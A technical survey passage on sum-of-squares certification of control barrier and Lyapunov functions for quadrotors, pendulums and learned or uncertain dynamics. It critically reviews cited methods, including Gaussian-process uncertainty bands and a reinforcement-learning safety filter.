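h_b = −x₁ − 2 − ½(x₂ + 1)² ≥ 0

where x₂ is the velocity. Under full braking ḣ_b = 1 at every state, so V = −h_b with γ = 0 is a valid start. It is a very cautious one: an object at rest belongs to the set only if it is at least 2.5 units from the boundary, although at rest any position short of the boundary is safe. With V of degree six and the controller and multipliers of degree two, the enlarged set let the filter leave the original input unchanged for longer.

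The second example is the sideways motion of a quadrotor, with position, velocity, roll angle and roll rate as its four states. The first backup set comes from a linearised model and a standard linear controller. V has degree four, and the controller and multipliers again have degree two. Chun and colleagues replace sin x₃, where x₃ is the roll angle, with x₃ − 0.166x₃³ rather than lifting the model, and they do not include a bound on the error in the program. Over the permitted roll angles of up to 15 degrees, the cubic is off by at most about three millionths, so the omission is a gap in the proof rather than a practical danger. The gain was modest, as the filter intervened only slightly later than before. Chun and colleagues plot the enlarged sets but do not report their areas or the computing times, and they leave systems with more states to future work.

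## A quadrotor: certifying a barrier without writing down a controller

An alternating search for a barrier usually searches for a polynomial controller as well. The safety filter does not use that controller and needs only a guarantee that an admissible input exists. Dai and Permenter therefore leave the controller out of the search, and they give two reasons.

A safe input may exist at every state even though no low-degree polynomial controller supplies it. Suppose a system with one state x and input limits |u| ≤ 2 needs an input of at least 1.9 for x between −1 and −0.2, and of at most −1.9 for x between 0.2 and 1. A controller that switches from 2 to −2 at x = 0 meets both requirements. A linear controller that reaches −1.9 at x = 0.2 would need −9.5 at x = 1, and every cubic that is steep enough near zero also breaks the limits somewhere between −1 and 1. *Verification and Synthesis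 of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the point more generally. With box limits, the input that raises h fastest jumps from one limit to the other whenever ∇h · g changes sign, so assuming a smooth controller is conservative. The loss matters only where the system needs nearly all of its available input. For ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 2, for example, the linear controller u = −x already keeps the largest possible set safe.

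The other reason is that a higher-degree controller requires more computation. The controller multiplies ∇h · g in the barrier condition, so raising its degree makes the polynomials longer and the semidefinite program larger.

### From "some input works" to a finite check

For a given h, we must prove that at every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some u in U satisfies ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x). Multipliers work well for proving statements about all x, but they can't directly express "some u". Dai and Permenter instead use the contrapositive, which has "every" for both x and u: at every state x, if every u in U violates this inequality, then h(x) < 0.

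It still concerns infinitely many inputs. But at a fixed state, ḣ is a linear function of u plus a constant, and on a polytope (a bounded region with flat faces, such as a box) such a function takes its largest value at a corner. If the corners u¹, …, uᴺ all fail, every other input fails too. So it is enough to prove that

if ḣ(x, uⁱ) ≤ −αh(x) for every corner uⁱ, then h(x) ≤ 0.

This has the familiar form "one polynomial inequality holds wherever some others do". A sufficient certificate consists of SOS multipliers μ₀, …, μ_N for which

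−(1 + μ₀)h + μ₁(ḣ(x, u¹) + αh) + … + μ_N(ḣ(x, uᴺ) + αh)

is SOS. To see why, suppose that h is positive at some state and that all the corners fail there. The first term is then negative and none of the others is positive, so the sum is negative, which an SOS polynomial never is. With h fixed, a single SDP does the check. Dai and Permenter actually require the condition for h > β, where β is a negative constant, so that it also covers the boundary and a strip outside it.

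The system ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 2 has the corners 2 and −2. Take h = 4 − x², which describes that largest set, and α = 1. Then

⅛(2 − x)²(ḣ(x, 2) + h) + ⅛(2 + x)²(ḣ(x, −2) + h) = (1 + ¾x²)h

as one can verify by inserting ḣ(x, ±2) = −2x² ∓ 4x. This is the certificate above with μ₀ = ¾x², and the polynomial that has to be SOS is simply zero. The identity covers the interior of the set, and the two endpoints follow by continuity.

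The multipliers in such a certificate contain a controller after all. Because ḣ depends linearly on u, averaging the corner inequalities with the weights μᵢ gives the same inequality for the averaged input

u(x) = (μ₁u¹ + … + μ_Nuᴺ) / (μ₁ + … + μ_N)

and an average of corners is always an allowed input. In the example it is u = −8x/(4 + x²), which never exceeds 2 in size, however large x becomes. Dai and Permenter describe their method as avoiding an explicit controller, and it does. But whenever this form of the certificate succeeds, one can read off a controller that is a ratio of polynomials. The gain over a polynomial controller is that the ratio respects the input limits automatically and can switch sharply between them.

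### What the check costs

A box for m inputs has 2ᵐ corners, so a quadrotor, with four rotors, has 16. The certificate above needs one multiplier for each corner, plus μ₀. It can fail for a valid h because it leaves out products of the corner inequalities.

The full certificate rests on the Positivstellensatz, a theorem from real algebraic geometry. To show that a polynomial p is nonnegative wherever the corner inequalities hold, it looks for polynomials q and r and a whole number k with

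q · p = p²ᵏ + r

where q and r are sums of products of the corner inequalities, each product with its own SOS multiplier. Such an identity exists exactly when the implication is true, provided the degrees may be as high as necessary. For fixed degrees and fixed k the search is still convex. But 16 inequalities have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different products, counting the empty one, and each needs a multiplier in both q and r. Dai and Permenter use the full certificate to check a function they already have. When they search for the function they drop the products, which would also multiply the unknown coefficients of h with one another.

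The search still alternates, because h multiplies the μᵢ, but it grows the set differently from the earlier searches. With h fixed, one program finds the largest ellipsoid of a chosen shape and centre inside the certified set, and another finds the multipliers. The next program fixes the multipliers and chooses h to maximize its minimum over the ellipsoid, which pushes the set's boundary away from the ellipsoid and leaves room for a larger one. Multiplying h by a large constant would raise that minimum without enlarging the set, so the program caps h at 1 at a chosen safe state. Alternatively, the engineer can list states that the set should cover, and the program maximizes the minimum of h over those states.

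### Three systems

Dai and Permenter mostly tested the idea on Lyapunov functions, which must meet a stronger condition than barriers. At every state in the region V < ρ except the goal, some allowed input must make V shrink at a rate of at least κV, so the machine can reach the goal as well as stay in the region. The same argument with the contrapositive and the corners applies.

| System | State variables | Input limits | Degree of V | Time per program |
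|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy system | 2 | ±0.4 | 8 | under 0.01 s |
| Pendulum | 3 (lifted) | ±4.6 N·m | 4 | about 0.15 s |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0 to 0.75 times the weight, per rotor | not reported | about 615 s |

The toy system is ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/6 − u. The search started from a disc of radius 0.55 and enlarged it considerably. Dai and Permenter then kept the final V and tested how large a region V ≤ ρ they could certify with polynomial controllers of increasing degree. Each of these regions was smaller than the one certified without writing down a controller. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because V came from their own search. A search that included a controller might have found a V better suited to that controller.

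The pendulum is a 1 kg mass on a 0.5 m rod, and the goal is the upright position. Gravity exerts a torque of about 4.9 N·m when the rod is horizontal, slightly more than the motor can produce, so the motor cannot lift the pendulum slowly and has to use momentum. The aim was to include the hanging rest position in the certified region, and a simulated swing-up from there succeeded. This position is demanding for V because the pendulum is at rest and gravity exerts no torque, so V can decrease only through its dependence on the angular velocity. If V were symmetric between left and right, its slope in that direction would be zero and no input could make it decrease, so V has to be asymmetric, with swinging up on one side favoured.

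Dai and Permenter describe the quadrotor's orientation by a unit quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to 1, which makes the equations polynomial. The search began with a quadratic function from a standard linear controller. The quadrotor's body is 15 centimetres long, and the final region includes states where it is at rest 10 metres from the goal and rolled by 100 degrees, or about 7 metres away and rolled by 140 degrees.

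On the same model, searching for a linear polynomial controller took 11 seconds, and searching for a cubic one took 1,540 seconds. The search for a degree-five controller ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB. Dai and Permenter attribute the growth to a matrix whose size rises with the thirteenth power of the controller's degree, because the model has 13 states. Their own method takes less than half as long as the cubic search but 56 times as long as the linear one. They don't report how large a region the linear controller certifies, so it is unclear what benefit the extra ten minutes per program bring on this model.

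Dai and Permenter computed a barrier only for the quadrotor, to keep it from sinking more than 15 centimetres below the goal. The search started from h = 0.0001 − V, which describes a tiny set, and expanded that set. In a simulated flight from one metre away, a controller that used only the Lyapunov function dropped below the limit, while one that used both functions stayed above it. They do not give the size of the final set.

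Without an explicit controller, the quadrotor also needs an onboard solver to compute its input at each step, whereas it could evaluate a polynomial controller directly.

### Two conditions, one input

The quadrotor flight combined a Lyapunov condition with a barrier condition. The certificates guarantee that each condition has an allowed input at every state of its region, but not that a single input satisfies both. In *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used the earlier method to design the two functions separately for a small system with one input, and found states inside both regions where no allowed input satisfies both conditions. The common remedy is to relax the Lyapunov condition, which keeps the machine safe but may leave it stuck away from its goal.

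Dai and colleagues use Farkas' lemma to rule out such states. The Lyapunov condition, the barrier condition and the input limits are all linear inequalities in u. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some nonnegative weights combine them into the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. The two functions are therefore compatible if no state in both regions has such weights. Dai and colleagues treat the weights as extra variables, written as squares so that they cannot be negative, and use multipliers to prove that the resulting polynomial equations and inequalities have no common solution.

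This removes the list of corners. Four inputs have eight upper and lower limits, which together with the two conditions give ten weights instead of 16 corners. Ten inputs would give 22 weights instead of 1,024 corners. However, each weight adds a variable to the polynomials, which enlarges the program. The search for V and h again alternates and has to start from a compatible pair.

Dai and colleagues' largest system is also a quadrotor with 13 states. Both functions have degree two, and a round of the search takes 213 seconds for the multipliers and 149 seconds for the functions. The multipliers have low degrees, and for two of them Dai and colleagues replaced the SOS requirement with a stricter one that is numerically easier. In the simulations the controller minimises thrust, so the quadrotor first sinks towards the ground, which is half a metre below the goal. The barrier condition then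 stops the descent, and the quadrotor climbs to its goal. Dai and colleagues note that a single polynomial needs a very high degree to follow a safe region with a complicated shape, and suggest combining several low-degree polynomials.

### Sorting states by the best input

With box limits, there is another way to remove "some input" from the barrier condition. Each actuator contributes most to ḣ at its upper limit if the corresponding entry of ∇h · g is positive, and at its lower limit if it is negative. The signs for m actuators divide the states into at most 2ᵐ groups, and the best input is a known constant within each group. The program checks the barrier condition separately in each group, using that group's best input.

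Zhao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, combine this division with a much smaller search. Their safety index, with its sign flipped so that safe states are positive, has the form h = h₀ + kḣ₀. Here h₀ measures the distance to the obstacle, and the term kḣ₀ makes the machine slow down before it gets there. To find h, they search for one number k, or a few numbers if the input acts on h₀ only through higher derivatives, instead of all the coefficients of a polynomial. They also restrict the multipliers to constants and fix the entries of the Gram matrix by a rule, which gives up the freedom that λ provided in Parrilo's example. They then solve a single nonconvex program from random starting points, without alternation.

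Their largest system, a planar robot arm with 14 joints, has 28 states, more than twice as many as the quadrotor. The average solve took 0.42 seconds, but only 34.7% of the 1,000 random starts led to a solution, compared with 99.5% for an arm with two joints. The problem is also easier than one that couples all 28 states, because Zhao and colleagues treat the joints as independent. The conditions therefore split into 14 small groups, each involving only one joint's angle and velocity. A quadrotor's equations don't separate like this, because the direction of its thrust depends on its tilt.

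*Synthesis and verification of robust-adaptive safe controllers* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2023) applies the same division to full polynomials. Its largest system is a planar quadrotor between two walls, with seven lifted state variables and two drag coefficients that the controller must estimate in flight. The barrier depends on these estimates as well as on the state. The alternating search took 337 rounds and 68,934 seconds (about 19 hours). In all 200 simulated flights, the filter kept the quadrotor inside the certified set against a controller designed to force it out.

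Kang and colleagues replace the corners with the conditions that characterise the best input, which are polynomial equations and inequalities in the input and some auxiliary variables. This also allows curved input limits, such as an ellipsoid. They solve a sequence of growing SDPs instead of alternating, and the results converge to the global optimum. For a fixed h, these programs can also return a state that refutes it. They tested discs around the origin on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard system with two states. For a disc of radius 0.32, the program returned the boundary points where x₁ = 0. The input has no effect there, so ḣ is always −0.09. Discs of radius 1 or more passed. They state that their method can handle only low-dimensional systems, and the oscillator is the only one they tried.

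### A barrier rate that varies with the state

Without input limits, the contrapositive only needs checking where ∇h · g = 0, because at any other state a strong enough input satisfies the barrier condition. Where ∇h · g = 0, the input has no effect on the condition, so ∇h · f + αh must be nonnegative.

Lin, Chong and Murguia (2025), in *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design via Sum-of-Squares*, replace the constant α in this condition with a positive polynomial λ(x). They then choose λ to maximise the margin, the lowest value of ∇h · f + λh over the states where ∇h · g = 0, as a reserve against disturbances. They leave input limits to later work, although they point out that a large λ can lead to aggressive inputs. Their only example is a linear system with two states and the given function

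h = 4.9 − 0.1x₁² − 0.15x₁x₂ − 0.1x₂².

The margin is 4.9 for α = 1 and rises to a reported 9.9 with a quadratic λ. The accompanying multiplier has coefficients of about 46 million and 62 million.

The reported margin of 9.9 cannot be right. At x₁ ≈ −10.58 and x₂ ≈ 7.94, both h and ∇h · g are zero, so neither λ nor the input affects the condition. At that point, ∇h · f equals 7.35, so the margin cannot exceed 7.35 for any λ. (This takes the first equation as ẋ₁ = x₂, which reproduces the margin of 4.9. With the printed ẋ₁ = −x₂, the value is −7.35 and h is not a valid barrier.) A constant rate of 1.5 attains the bound of 7.35, so a varying rate cannot improve the margin in this example. Very large multiplier coefficients are a warning sign, because an error that is tiny relative to 62 million can still be large relative to a margin of 9.9.

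## Dynamics learned from data: putting the model's uncertainty into the program

A certificate holds for the equations in the program, but a real machine never follows them exactly. Engineers can measure the difference. In the model

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

the polynomials f and g are known, and d is an unknown function that collects what they leave out, such as friction or air drag. Prajna and Jadbabaie's unknown constant p had known limits, but here the unknown is a whole function. Subtracting f(x) + g(x)u from a measured ẋ gives a noisy value of d at one state. The certificate needs limits on d at every state, including those without measurements.

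### A band around the estimate

A Gaussian process supplies an estimate of d at every state together with its uncertainty. It starts from a probability distribution over functions, in which the values of d at any two states x and y are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance k(x, y). The function k, called the kernel, determines how much a measurement at one state reveals about another. After N measurements with noise variance σₙ², the distribution has the mean and variance

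m(x) = k\*(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k\*(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k\*(x)

where y lists the measured values, the matrix K contains the covariances between the measured states, and k\*(x) lists the covariances between x and those states. (From here on, σ is a standard deviation and s a multiplier.)

Once the data are fixed, x enters these formulas only through the kernel. The most widely used kernel decays exponentially with the squared distance between x and y, so neither m nor σ² is a polynomial. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi et al., 2016) avoids the need for polynomials by checking its stability condition on a grid of states, with a margin to cover the states in between. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and 10²⁶ for the 13 variables of the quadrotor. The method also keeps the Lyapunov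 function and controller fixed while the model improves.

Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020), in *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, use the kernel

k(x, y) = a₁²xᵀy + a₂²(xᵀy)² + … + aₚ²(xᵀy)ᵖ

which makes m a polynomial of degree p and σ² a polynomial of degree 2p. The kernel has no constant term, so m and σ are both zero at the origin. This suits their purpose, which is to prove that the system returns to an equilibrium there. If the uncertainty at the equilibrium were positive, no proof could exclude a small push away from it.

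The model's claim about d is that |d(x) − m(x)| ≤ κσ(x), where κ is a chosen number of standard deviations. This is not yet a polynomial inequality, because σ is a square root. But if w stands for the error d − m, squaring gives w² ≤ κ²σ²(x), which is polynomial in x and w. The program treats w as an extra variable, and a multiplier restricts it to the band. For a barrier function, the condition with one unknown component becomes that

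∇h · (f + gu + m + w) + λ₁h − s(κ²σ² − w²)

is SOS in x and w together, with s also SOS. Each further unknown component adds another variable and another multiplier.

### What the settings do to the certified set

The one-state system from before shows the effect of the settings. Let ẋ = x + u + d(x) with |u| ≤ 2, and take the simplest kernel, k(x, y) = a²xy. Under this kernel, d is a straight line through the origin whose slope has standard deviation a before any data. Suppose the true function is d = 0.5x, so the largest set that any controller can keep safe is |x| ≤ 4/3. One measurement at x = 0.5 returns the correct value, 0.25. With a = 0.5 and σₙ = 0.1, the formulas give m = 0.431x and σ = 0.186|x|.

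For h = c − x², the controller u = −bx and λ₁ = 0, the polynomial that has to be SOS is

2(b − 1.431)x² − 2xw − s(0.0345κ²x² − w²).

Its Gram matrix in the monomials x and w has rows (2(b − 1.431) − 0.0345κ²s, −1) and (−1, s). A suitable constant s exists exactly when b ≥ 1.431 + 0.186κ, so the controller must handle the steepest line in the band. The input limit then restricts the certified set to |x| ≤ 2/b.

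| Kernel setting a | Noise setting σₙ | κ | Largest certified x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no data yet | 3 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 3 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.46 |

The last certificate is false, because no allowed input can hold the system beyond 1.33. Its SOS proof is correct for the band it uses, but that band excludes the true slope of 0.5. With a = 0.1, the model assumes from the start that the slope is near zero, so one measurement moves the estimate only to 0.1, and the band ends at 0.37.

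Engineers normally fix the learning hyperparameters (the kernel weights, σₙ and κ) before running the SOS program. If the program also searched over them, it would no longer be a semidefinite program, because the kernel weights and σₙ enter σ² through an inverse matrix and κ² multiplies the unknown s. More seriously, maximising the certified set does not favour accurate settings. In the example, the program would set a = 0, which removes both the estimate and its uncertainty and certifies |x| ≤ 2, the answer for a system without d. The settings have to come from physical knowledge or from how well the model predicts measurements.

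### A pendulum that explores its certified region

Devonport and colleagues use the band in a loop:

1. From the initial model, compute a controller and a region V ≤ c in which V decreases for every d in the band.
2. Start inside the region and collect data with a separate exploration controller.
3. Recompute m and σ² with the new data.
4. Solve the SOS program again for a new V, a new controller and a new region, then return to step 2.

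As in the earlier searches, the SOS method alternates between solving for V and solving for the other unknowns. It certifies a region of attraction, from which every trajectory returns to the equilibrium. Here too, h = c − V could serve as a barrier function, but Devonport and colleagues leave barrier certificates with unsafe states to future work.

The exploration controller solves a small quadratic program at each moment, much like a safety filter. The program chooses the input that raises σ² fastest along the trajectory, with a penalty on large inputs, while requiring that V not increase at either edge of the band. Checking the two edges is enough when there is one unknown component. With several, the worst case can combine the upper edge of one component with the lower edge of another, and the two constraints do not cover that combination.

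Devonport and colleagues tested the loop in simulation on a pendulum near its upright position. The motor's torque limit equals the torque of gravity at 30 degrees, so the motor cannot bring the pendulum back from rest at any larger angle. The known part of the model is a linearisation that omits the torque limit, so the unknown part, d, contains the curvature of the sine and the effect of the limit. Because d depends on the input, they made the torque command a third state and controlled its rate of change. They set the hyperparameters by hand, using a kernel of degree three with a₁² = a₂² = 0.075 and a₃² = 1.5, σₙ² = 0.01 and κ = 3, and kept the first two weights small to express trust in the linear model.

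The initial region covered deviations from rest of up to about 4.5 degrees. After one exploration run, starting from rest at 3 degrees, the new region covered 16.5 degrees. Devonport and colleagues ran the program only twice, before and after this exploration. They simulated a second exploration from 14 degrees but did not compute a third region. They report neither the number of measurements nor the computing time.

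They attribute the growth to a better estimate and to a variance that fell at every state. The fall in variance deserves caution because it depends on the kernel. They also say that σ² returns to its initial value far from the data, which is true of kernels that decay with distance but not of this one. A cubic polynomial in three variables that vanishes at the origin has 19 coefficients, and measurements that reduce the uncertainty in those coefficients narrow the band everywhere. In the one-state example, too, a measurement at 0.5 reduced the uncertainty at every x by the same factor.

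That is justified if d is a cubic polynomial, but the effect of a torque limit is not a cubic polynomial. It is exactly zero until the command reaches the limit and then grows linearly, so it cannot be learned from small motions. Devonport and colleagues do not say whether the exploration run reached the limit. The step from 4.5 to 16.5 degrees therefore depends on the assumed shape of d as well as on the data.

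### What the probability covers

Their theorem states that the computed region lies inside the true region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that κ² is at least

β = 2‖d‖² + 300 G ln³(N/δ).

Here ‖d‖ measures the size of d relative to the kernel, and G is the largest amount of information that N measurements can carry about d. With N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 131,700 G, so κ would have to be at least 363√G. κ = 3 satisfies this only if G is below 0.00007, meaning the measurements could carry almost no information about d. Devonport and colleagues assume that a constant bounds √β, and they do not specify δ for κ = 3. A band of three standard deviations is a sensible engineering choice, but the theorem does not give a probability for it.

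The theorem also has two gaps when d is not a polynomial. Devonport and colleagues assume that some polynomial stays within ε of d and treat the difference as measurement noise. The bound then applies to that polynomial, so d can leave the band by up to ε. Adding ε to the program as a second bounded error would fix this. The other gap would remain, because Berkenkamp and colleagues' statement of the same bound requires the noise to have mean zero, whereas an approximation error is a fixed function of the state.

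Later work used different bounds on the learning error. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) uses a deterministic bound, which always holds under its assumptions but is more conservative. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) derives both a probabilistic and a deterministic bound for noise with known limits, and applies them to barrier functions for systems with random disturbances.

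### Chebyshev approximation and its remainder

The known part of a model may also contain terms that are not polynomials. Han and Huang (2022), in *Sum-of-Squares Program and Safe Learning On Maximizing the Region of Attraction*, replace such terms with Chebyshev interpolants, polynomials that match a function at points crowded towards the ends of an interval. The error has an explicit bound on the interval from −1 to 1 if the function is analytic there and extends to an ellipse in the complex plane with foci ±1. If the ellipse's semi-axes add up to ρ and the function's size on it is at most M, a degree-n interpolant is off by at most

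4Mρ⁻ⁿ/(ρ − 1).

For sin x with n = 5, ρ = 12 gives an error below 0.0003. A program could treat this error as another variable with fixed limits.

Han and Huang state the bound but do not use it in the proof. They add the remainder to d and let a Gaussian process learn the sum. Their SOS constraints contain d but no multiplier that limits it. If d is a free variable, the constraints have no useful solution, because ∇V · d takes arbitrarily large values of either sign wherever ∇V is nonzero. If d stands for the estimate m, the program is solvable but ignores the uncertainty. *On Estimating the Probabilistic Region of Attraction for Partially Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Huang and Han, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the method, explicitly uses only m. Both papers use the exponentially decaying kernel and make only the mean polynomial, so σ² cannot enter the program as it does in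 the work of Devonport and colleagues.

The omission matters in Han and Huang's two-state example, which contains the term 1 − √|eˣ¹cos x₁|. They approximate this term with a degree-four polynomial for x₁ between −2 and 2. The term is not analytic at x₁ = ±π/2, where the square root has sharp points, so the error bound does not apply. The polynomial through the five Chebyshev points differs from the true term by about 0.92 at x₁ = π/2.

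The data that should correct this are about 300 measurements, taken every 0.1 seconds along one 30-second trajectory starting at (−0.5, 0.2). The root-mean-square error was 0.00009 on this trajectory and 0.0003 on a second one from (−0.4, 0.4). Both start less than 0.6 from the origin, so these small errors are weak evidence of the model's accuracy near π/2. A three-state example used about 600 measurements, and its polynomial estimate had an error of about 0.006.

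The search extends the alternation of Wang, Han and Egerstedt with a step that improves the Lyapunov function, and it produced visibly larger regions than the Lyapunov function alone. Both papers attach a probability of (1 − δ)ᴺ to such regions for N measurements, which is hard to use because it falls as data accumulate. With δ = 0.01 and 300 measurements, it is 5%. Huang and Han nevertheless report 95% to 97% for a two-state system after ten rounds of learning, with κ fixed at 2. Their listed computing time for that system rose from 36 seconds in the first round to 1,753 seconds in the tenth.

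### Fitting the motion and the barrier together

All these methods first fit a model and then look for a certificate. *Learning Barrier-Certified Polynomial Dynamical Systems for Obstacle Avoidance with Robots* (Schonger, Kussaba and colleagues, 2024) does both in one optimisation problem. A person guides a robot's hand through a task while the robot records positions and velocities. The learned polynomial system ẋ = f(x) is meant to reproduce the motion and also give the robot a safe direction from places the demonstrations never visited.

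The objective is the sum of squared differences between the recorded velocities and f. The constraints, with the safe side written as h ≥ 0, require that

- a Lyapunov function V decrease everywhere except at the goal;
- h be nonnegative at the starting states and negative on the obstacles;
- ḣ be nonnegative in a narrow band around h = 0;
- every demonstrated position lie in the set h ≥ 0.

With this band in place of the boundary alone, the drifting system is no longer a counterexample to Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorem.

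The coefficients of f, V, h and the multipliers are all unknown, and f multiplies the gradients of both V and h. Schonger and colleagues solve for all of them together instead of alternating, using PENBMI, a solver for bilinear matrix inequalities, with the convex solver MOSEK. The starting point comes from a convex problem in which f is linear and V is the squared distance to the goal. The solver still has difficulty finding a solution for some datasets, and the remedy is to try other settings and starting values.

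The motions are planar, so x has two components. For four motions from the LASA handwriting dataset, with 100 samples per demonstration and an elliptical obstacle, f has degree four or five, V two or four, and h three or four. For a seven-joint Franka Emika arm, Schonger and colleagues recorded 14 demonstrations of an S-shaped motion between two boxes and kept 100 points from each. In this experiment, f has degree five and 40 coefficients, V has degree two, and h has degree four and 15 coefficients. They checked the resulting systems with SMT solvers, which search for a state that violates a formula or prove that none exists. When the researchers pushed the arm to other places in the certified set, it returned to the goal without crossing the boundary.

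This joint fit is legitimate because f is a motion for the robot to follow, so the designer may change it to make the certificate succeed. But the drag on a vehicle is a physical fact, and fitting it to suit the certificate would repeat the mistake of choosing a = 0. Because the designer chooses f, the certificate includes no uncertainty about it. The certificate covers only the commanded motion, and a separate controller has to make the arm follow that motion closely enough.

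In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) replace the three polynomials with neural networks. They argue that polynomials limit the shapes of motions and obstacles, and that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. They check the conditions at randomly drawn states and use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to bound the probability of a violation at a new random state, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof for every state.

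### Noisy and partial measurements

Devonport and colleagues assume that sensors measure the whole state. Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, need only noisy outputs, such as a position without its velocity. They consider a discrete-time system without inputs, x⁺ = f_θ(x), where x⁺ is the next state and f_θ is a polynomial of known form with unknown parameters θ.

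Their method begins with a probability distribution for θ and the initial state. A sampling algorithm proposes values for both, simulates the trajectory and compares it with the recorded outputs. It tends to keep proposals that explain the outputs well, so the retained samples represent the systems that are still plausible. An SOS program uses one group of samples to find a candidate h, which must satisfy

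h(f_θ(x)) − h(x) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

throughout the certified set, where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero and stays below its argument. Inserting f_θ into h multiplies their degrees: a barrier of degree four and dynamics of degree three give a polynomial of degree twelve.

Lefringhausen and colleagues then test the candidate on a separate group of samples. If it failed for 1% of the plausible systems, the probability that 299 independent samples all pass would be below 5%. Extra test samples strengthen the guarantee and require more computing time but no new experiments. But the guarantee depends on the initial distribution, because the true system has to be a plausible draw from it. It also assumes independent samples, but the algorithm produces correlated ones. Lefringhausen and colleagues discard some samples between those they keep, which makes the rest only approximately independent.

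A known bound on the disturbance can replace a probability distribution. *Data-Efficient Control of Polynomial Systems via Physics-Guided Quadratic Constraints* (2025) uses such a bound to construct control barrier certificates for discrete-time polynomial systems from a single noisy trajectory of inputs and states. The method requires measurements of the full state.

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, also use a single trajectory, but without noise. They write the system as x⁺ = A D(x), where D(x) is a known list of N functions that contains every term of the true dynamics and the matrix A is unknown. If the N functions, evaluated along the trajectory, are linearly independent, the data determine A exactly, so the certificate has no uncertainty to cover. An SMT solver can then check a neural barrier function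 against the recovered model. Wooding and colleagues mention noisy data only as a possible extension. The assumption that D(x) contains every term is also hard to check with little data, because with exactly N samples the model fits perfectly even if a term is missing. Only further samples can reveal the error.

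## A pendulum trained by reinforcement learning with a sum-of-squares program in the loop

Engineers can also train the controller itself by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its controller to collect more reward. This is risky on a real machine, because a half-trained controller may drive it into an unsafe state. Huang, Li and Han (2022), in *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control*, put a sum-of-squares program into the training loop to correct each action before the machine carries it out. They claim that the program searches for the optimal controller and tunes the learning hyperparameters at the same time.

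### An action with three parts

The learner is Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as torques. It trains two neural networks, an actor that maps a state to an action and a critic that estimates the total reward that will follow a given action in a given state, with later rewards discounted. DDPG stores every state, action, reward and next state, and trains the critic on samples of these so that its estimate for one step matches the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. It then adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate, but nothing in this procedure keeps the state in a safe region.

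The machine therefore carries out a sum of three terms,

u = u_actor + u_past + u_new

where u_actor is the learned action and u_new is the latest correction from the SOS program. The middle term, u_past, comes from a third neural network, which estimates the sum of all the corrections that the program made in earlier rounds of training.

Suppose in some state the actor proposes 6 and the program adds −4, so the machine applies 2. The third network then learns −4 for this state. If the actor proposes 6 again, the network supplies the −4 and the program adds nothing. If the actor proposes 7, the network still supplies −4, the program adds −1, and the network's target becomes −5. The network thus takes over corrections the program has already computed, so the program supplies only the remainder.

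Huang and colleagues took this structure from a 2019 method by Cheng, Orosz and colleagues. It protects the machine starting with the first episode, when the actor is at its worst, and the actor learns from the actions the machine carried out. The earlier method combines linear barrier functions with a quadratic program. Huang and colleagues allow polynomial barriers, whose safe region can have a curved boundary. Such a region can let a pendulum move fast near the middle of its range but only slowly near its limits.

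### Which quantities the program tunes

The algorithm takes the barrier function h as an input, so the sum-of-squares program does not search for it, even though finding h is much of the work.

The "hyperparameters" in the claim are φ, the weights of the network that produces u_past. These are ordinary fitted weights, whereas a hyperparameter is usually a setting that the engineer chooses before training. The SOS program solves only for the correction and the multipliers, and a separate training step then adjusts φ to match the accumulated corrections. The controller and φ change during the same training run, but no single optimisation chooses both.

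The literature on learned control uses similar words for several different things:

| Quantity | What it is | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| φ | weights of the correction network | training on past corrections, outside the SOS program |
| Learning rate, discount factor, network size | hyperparameters of the learner | the engineer, before training |
| Kernel weights, σₙ, κ | settings of a Gaussian-process model | the engineer or a fit to data, before the SOS program runs |
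| Barrier rate | setting of the safety condition | the engineer, or the SOS program if it is an unknown there |

The barrier rate is the only setting that SOS programs commonly search for, and Huang and colleagues' program does not have one.

### The constraint on the safe set

Huang and colleagues work in discrete time. The model is

x⁺ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

where x⁺ is the state one step later and d is the unknown part, which a Gaussian process estimates from data. The change in h over one step is Δh = h(x⁺) − h(x). A polynomial μ describes each unsafe region. The program looks for a polynomial controller u(x) and SOS multipliers L and M for which

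Δh − Lh and −Δh − Mμ

are both SOS.

If Δh − Lh is SOS, then Δh ≥ Lh ≥ 0 at every state with h ≥ 0, so the safe set is invariant. But the condition is stricter than invariance requires. Like the early barrier definitions, it never lets the state move closer to the boundary, so the region the learner can explore can only shrink. With h = 1 − x², for example, an agent at x = 0 could not move at all.

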